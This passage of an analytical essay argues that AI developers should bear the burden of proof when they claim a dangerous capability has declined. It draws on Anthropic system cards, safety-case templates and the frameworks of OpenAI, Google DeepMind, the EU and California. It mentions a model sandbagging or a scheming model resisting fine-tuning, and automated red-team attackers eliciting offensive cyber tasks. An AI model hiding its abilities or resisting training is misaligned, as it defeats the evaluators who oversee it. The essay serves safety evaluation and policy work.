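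The ratio of 100 is invented, and needless safeguards can be a serious nuisance. Anthropic's model Fable 5 runs behind strict automated filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that safety filters intervened 42% of the time when Fable 5 took a capability benchmark called FrontierBench, against 5% for the later Opus 5. Such interventions disrupt people doing legitimate work. But even if wrongly relaxing a safeguard were only five times as bad as keeping a needless one, the developer would have to be about 83% sure that the ability was gone before it made sense to assume so. An ordinary test score can't provide that much confidence when the model used to score well.

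### Starting from the earlier checkpoint

Common-law courts sometimes apply a presumption of continuance, assuming that a state of affairs persists for as long as such things usually last. They can presume that someone alive in March is still alive in June, but not a century later. Heron's score of 64% is direct evidence that its weights once supported the ability, while the later score of 27% is evidence only that Heron no longer displays it. Until someone investigates, it is natural to assume that the ability is still there.

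How strongly we should assume that the ability remains depends on how long suppressed abilities usually last. The recovery experiments showed that they have usually lasted after deliberate unlearning. Nobody has a similar record for accidental declines, so the assumption is weaker there and less evidence should be enough to overturn it. The assumption would also no longer hold if the developer showed that the 64% came from test questions that had leaked into the training data.

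The same reasoning doesn't justify suspecting every model of every ability. If a small translation model has never done well on a biology test, there is no earlier evidence that it had the ability, and asking its developer to spend a month trying to recover that ability would be silly.

Anthropic already applies something like the stricter rule to biology. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treats Opus 5 as crossing the threshold because the model is broadly more capable than models it had already treated that way as a precaution.

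A small decline in the spring of 2026 tested this approach. Claude Opus 4.8 was an upgrade to Opus 4.7, but it scored slightly lower on all four of Anthropic's automated measures for that threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), an unofficial Chinese translation, gives Opus 4.7 scores of 0.82 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks and 0.50 on a set of virology questions with images. The Opus 4.8 card reports 0.77, 0.89 and 0.47. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, Opus 4.7 succeeded for eight of ten pathogens and Opus 4.8 for seven.

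The drops are small and may be noise, but one took Opus 4.8 below 0.80, the level at which Anthropic considers a result on the long tasks notable. Anthropic continued to treat the model as capable of giving dangerous help and kept the strong filters.

### How a safety case carries the burden

A safety case is a practical way to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to write down the whole argument and support each part. In Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattack risks, the top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

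The developer starts by describing the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm. In one of the template's examples, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure at the level of an apprentice security specialist. The developer then chooses hacking puzzles as a proxy for this work and finds out how well real apprentices do on them. If the model, or a person using it, scores below the apprentices, the developer can claim that the model doesn't create this risk.

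That conclusion holds only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. Goemans and colleagues group the reasons they might not have into too little effort by the testers and sandbagging by the model. If fine-tuning doesn't raise the model's score, that is evidence against both, because training a capable model on good solutions should raise its score whether the testers had prompted it badly or it had been holding back.

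They also list ways in which this evidence can fail:

- A government might have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws, and so get more out of the model.
- The example solutions might suit the model badly. It might be unable to learn the testers' method and yet able to solve the problem in a way that they hadn't thought of.
- The fine-tuning might fail to settle on a solution, or might not carry over to new problems.
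- A scheming model might resist the training, although Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that this would take a sudden jump in ability.

Setting a cautious threshold helps with the first problem and perhaps with the others. The template includes no evidence for several claims, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge are assumptions. One is that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might miss an ability.

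The template has a gap when the developer reports a decline. It assumes that nothing is known about the model beforehand, so poor results on the puzzles count straightforwardly in the developer's favour. Heron's earlier score of 64% is already a defeater for the claim that the model lacks the ability. The developer's safety case therefore needs a different central claim, that nobody with the stated attack budget can make the current weights regain the ability the earlier checkpoint showed. The table lists what would have to support this claim.

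| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's score really fell | Both checkpoints' results on the same test, with refusals counted separately | A grading fault, or refusals mistaken for ignorance |
| The testers tried as hard as the expected attacker would | Records of every attempt, including failed fine-tuning runs, and an outside review | An attacker with better data or more time |
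| Their methods can find hidden abilities | Results on password-locked copies of the earlier checkpoint | An ability hidden in a way that the locked copies don't imitate |
| An attacker can't use the earlier checkpoint instead | Security and access records for the stored weights | Theft, or an earlier release |
| The results still apply | The date of the tests and a record of exactly which weights the testers used | Further training, or a newly published attack |

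If the developer can't support one of these claims, the earlier score still applies, and Heron keeps the safeguards of a model that scores 64%. The critic doesn't have to prove anything. If the developer intends to publish the weights, Goemans and colleagues say it may need to use more foresight in making its argument.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. For a claim that an ability has declined, the detection rate on locked copies would be a good place to start, because it is one of the few numbers in the argument that testers can measure.

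### Which checkpoint's score counts

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model taken during training. It also makes "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards and so rarely refuse. According to the Chinese translation of the Anthropic card, the company ran the automated chemical and biological tests of Opus 4.7 on both kinds of version at several points in training and reported the highest score on each test as its estimate of the model's maximum capability. Tests by human experts take longer, so Anthropic ran those on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot.

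Reporting a model's highest score from any point in training is a simple way to presume that an ability persists. Under this rule, Heron's developer would still report 64% after a late fall to 27%. The rule slightly overstates ability, since the highest of many scores is partly luck, but overstating a dangerous ability is safer than understating it.

It catches a decline only if the developer happened to test the model while the score was high. Testing a helpful-only version rules out refusal as the cause of a low score, but the model could still have a latent ability that the test didn't reveal.

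Anthropic uses a looser standard for the release decision. According to the cards for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the company relies on the capabilities of the version it plans to release and on trends it saw during training. This standard works well when scores rise, but it doesn't specify whether a falling score is reassuring or a reason to look more closely.

A low score can also lead a developer to test less. Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Opus 4.8 because it was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic left out sessions with experts and trials measuring how much the model helps people. That is reasonable for a model that was never as strong, but it would be a mistake for one whose score has fallen, because the developer would be using a low score on the automated tests to justify skipping the tests that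 might show the score is misleading.

### Claude Opus 4.7: an attempted reduction

In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This is the company's most explicit public report of trying to lower a dangerous ability. "Differentially" suggests that it wanted to hold down these abilities while the others improved.

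Anthropic's announcement compares Opus 4.7's cyber abilities with those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release widely. But Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so Opus 4.7 would probably have trailed it anyway. The more useful comparison is with Opus 4.6, which Opus 4.7 replaced. The figures below come from thezvi's summary of the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026).

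| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym, reproducing known software flaws | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Complete attacks on Firefox 147 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Partial attacks on Firefox 147 | 22.8% | 45.2% | Not given |

None of these results shows a clear fall in ability. The scores on the puzzles and the known flaws hardly changed, and partial attacks on Firefox became about twice as common. If Anthropic made 250 attempts with each model, as it later did with Opus 5, the figures for complete attacks amount to three successes for one model and two for the other.

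The model also became much better at programming in the same upgrade. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%. Better programmers are often better at finding flaws in programs, so one might have expected the cyber scores to rise too. They mostly didn't, which is some evidence that Anthropic's efforts worked. The evidence is rather weak, though, because Cybench has almost no room left for improvement and the partial Firefox attacks suggest the opposite.

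A proper measurement would compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the efforts to reduce its cyber abilities, or at least with a checkpoint from before those efforts began. Neither the announcement nor thezvi's summary gives such a comparison or mentions an attempt to restore the abilities by fine-tuning. So the published figures don't establish how much the abilities fell, or whether they would stay low if someone tried to restore them.

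Anthropic said only that it had experimented with reducing the model's cyber capabilities, and it released the model with filters that detect and block high-risk cyber requests instead of relying on the reduction. The press was less careful and reported the experiment as an accomplished reduction. The Decoder wrote in its headline that the company was "deliberately scaling back cyber capabilities", and ITPro, a news site, ran Bathgate's article, *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, with a headline that Anthropic had "toned down" the model's cyber uses.

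Later tests show more clearly what the model could still do. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, describes an automated attacker that tries to get other models to complete offensive cyber tasks. It has up to 400 turns and can start again if blocked. It succeeded on most of the tasks with Opus 4.7, even with that model's default filters on, and on 5% with Fable 5. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is an expert hacker. But whatever ability the training had reduced, the model kept enough to complete most of the tasks. Anthropic had also built the attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training.

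### Claude Opus 5: training left out

Three months later, Anthropic made a different kind of statement, saying that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill probably came from general improvement. This describes how the model was trained, but a reader might take it to mean that the model would have little cybersecurity skill.

Anthropic's test results show how wrong that would be. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in attacking the software engine inside the Chrome browser, Opus 4.8 produced two complete attacks and Opus 5 produced 99. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced 22 complete attacks in 250 attempts and Opus 5 produced 131. Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for this work at the time, produced 132 on ExploitBench and 221 on the Firefox test. Leaving out deliberate cyber training may have kept Opus 5 behind Mythos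 5, but Opus 5 still did far better than the previous Opus model.

This weakens any argument about Heron based only on what the developer did or didn't train. If general improvement can produce that much new ability, a summer of training on programming could help restore an old one. A statement about training data may help explain a low score, but the developer still has to measure what the model can do.

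The measurements of Opus 5 also leave some room for doubt. Anthropic turned its filters off for the tests, which is the right way to measure ability. But it chose not to build special software to raise the ExploitBench scores, and it reports no fine-tuning to raise scores in its cyber chapter. The UK AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints on simulated networks and found them similar to Mythos 5. The checkpoints completed one simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, and the institute said that allowing more text per attempt would probably improve the results.

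Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not as strong as Mythos 5. The institute's finding doesn't contradict this, because the tests differed and Opus 5 was noticeably better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. But the institute tested early checkpoints, and most of Anthropic's figures come from the final one. Anyone who wanted to call the difference a decline during training would first have to run the same tests on the early and final checkpoints.

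A similar dispute arose over biology. Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 partly because Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. thezvi replies that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit", and that such a user would notice the wasted hours and give better instructions. He has a point, because a weakness that better instructions could fix reflects the test more than the model. Under the stricter rule, the developer would have to try those instructions before counting the weakness as a limit. He also thinks that leaving out cyber training can only delay the problem.

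### What the rules require

Current rules mix the two assumptions. Most companies' frameworks set a danger threshold and require strong safeguards once a model reaches it. In effect, they treat a model as safe unless testers show it has the ability, but they make this standard stricter with rules about how hard the testers must look.

When testers search for a dangerous ability under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, they are supposed to approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, using a version that hardly ever refuses and the best available supporting software. The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if OpenAI plans to release the weights, and OpenAI followed that approach when it tested gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework likewise calls for testing with supporting software and other enhancements.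 Under it, developers write a safety case for release once a model has reached a critical level, so a model that appears to have dropped below that level would not need one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more often. Under the October 2024 version, testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning. Under version 3.3, which applied to Opus 4.8, the company must publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. A model whose scores have fallen would be unlikely to trigger that duty.

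Lower scores also lead to narrower safeguards. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released in September 2026, the biology filters it had used for Opus 5 rather than the broader ones it uses for Opus 5.5, because it estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was much less able to help develop new weapons. That is reasonable for a model that has never scored higher, but doing the same for Heron would mean relying entirely on the 27% result.

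The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to the stricter rule. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, using methods such as fine-tuning. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. A developer that relies on unlearning as a safeguard would therefore have to test whether fine-tuning reverses it.

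The code also lets a developer skip some duties, including independent outside testing, if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on a set of quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would increase the risk. A developer with a 64% checkpoint in storage could hardly claim to know of no such difference for Heron, but the code would be clearer if it explicitly excluded such cases.

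American state law mainly requires disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a model, but lets them choose the tests. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have gone further by requiring developers to explain how their testing dealt with changes made to a model after its original training. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's act.

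One provision of the Californian law bears directly on reported declines. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that announced the removal of an ability after seeing it return in its own fine-tuning tests would be in trouble. One that never ran such tests might well be able to plead good faith, which again gives developers a reason not to test.

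| Rules | Trying to bring the ability out | Modified weights | What a lower score can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Required, without refusals | Fine-tuning suggested if the weights will be public | Safeguards required at a higher level may no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Expected, with supporting software | Could count among other enhancements | A safety case may no longer be necessary |
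| Anthropic's policy and practice | Versions without refusals, tools and improved prompts | An earlier version named fine-tuning and theft | No new risk analysis, fewer tests, narrower filters |
| EU code | Required, to match relevant attackers | Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks | Some duties fall away |
| Californian law | Developer describes its own methods | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

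These rules mostly compare a model with a fixed threshold or with another model. For a decline, the most important comparison is between a model and its own earlier checkpoint, but developers make that comparison mainly through testing habits such as Anthropic's practice of reporting the highest score.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave the "significant" help described in its threshold for new biological weapons, if the threshold was read very literally. By the time Opus 4.8 came out in May, the company had reworded the threshold to require that a model stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic says this clarifies what it had always meant, and that may be true, but a model now has to do more to count as dangerous. If a company can restate the threshold while it is assessing its own models,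 it has less to prove than it appears to.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

The stricter rule requires a serious attempt to recover the ability within a stated budget, which a developer can complete. It doesn't require proof that every attack would fail, which no number of failed attacks could provide. A developer who objects that nobody can show an ability is gone shouldn't announce that it is gone.

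Heron's developer can also avoid having to prove anything by treating Heron as a model that scores 64% and keeping the safeguards that such a model needs. Anthropic does much the same when it can't tell whether a model passes its lower biology threshold. The developer has to prove the decline only if it wants to use it to justify something, such as weaker filters or permission to publish. A model with open weights has no filters to keep, so the cautious choice may be not to publish it.

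A more serious worry is that critics could keep asking for one more attack. To prevent this, the developer can agree on the terms of the test with an outside reviewer beforehand. Once Heron has passed, the burden of proof should shift to critics who still think the ability is there. They would have to name a specific attack that the testers missed and give some reason to think it would work. The burden would stay with them until the developer trained Heron further or somebody published a relevant new method.

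### Would strict demands discourage developers?

The stricter rule might also backfire. Anthropic voluntarily tried to reduce the cyber abilities of Opus 4.7 and disclosed the attempt. If each such disclosure brought demands for months of expensive tests, the company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing next time, or its managers might decide that the experiment wasn't worth the trouble.

A developer should have to prove that a dangerous ability is gone if it wants credit for removing it, but not just to train the ability down, as long as it leaves its other safeguards in place. Even an unproven reduction may do some good, because casual users who don't know how to restore the ability get less help, and so do customers who get past the filters. Opus 4.7 fits this approach fairly well, since Anthropic added filters to the reduction and let security professionals apply for exemptions.

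The amount of evidence required can also depend on what the developer wants to do. A short fine-tuning run on harmless biology is inexpensive and would expose the most fragile kinds of unlearning within a day. A developer that only wants to mention a decline in a report could run that test and publish the result. A developer that wants to remove its filters or release the weights should go through the full attempt to recover the ability.

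The incentive to avoid early testing is harder to remove. Heron's developer has to explain the 64% only because it tested the earlier checkpoint. A competitor that ran no biology tests until the end of training would have a single score of 27% and nothing to explain. Over time, a rule that penalises early testing will lead fewer companies to do it. The best remedy is probably to require tests at regular points in training, so that companies gain nothing by skipping them. Where a developer has no earlier scores, a reviewer could start from those of similar models trained on similar data. If those models score around 80%, a lone result of 27% also needs an explanation.
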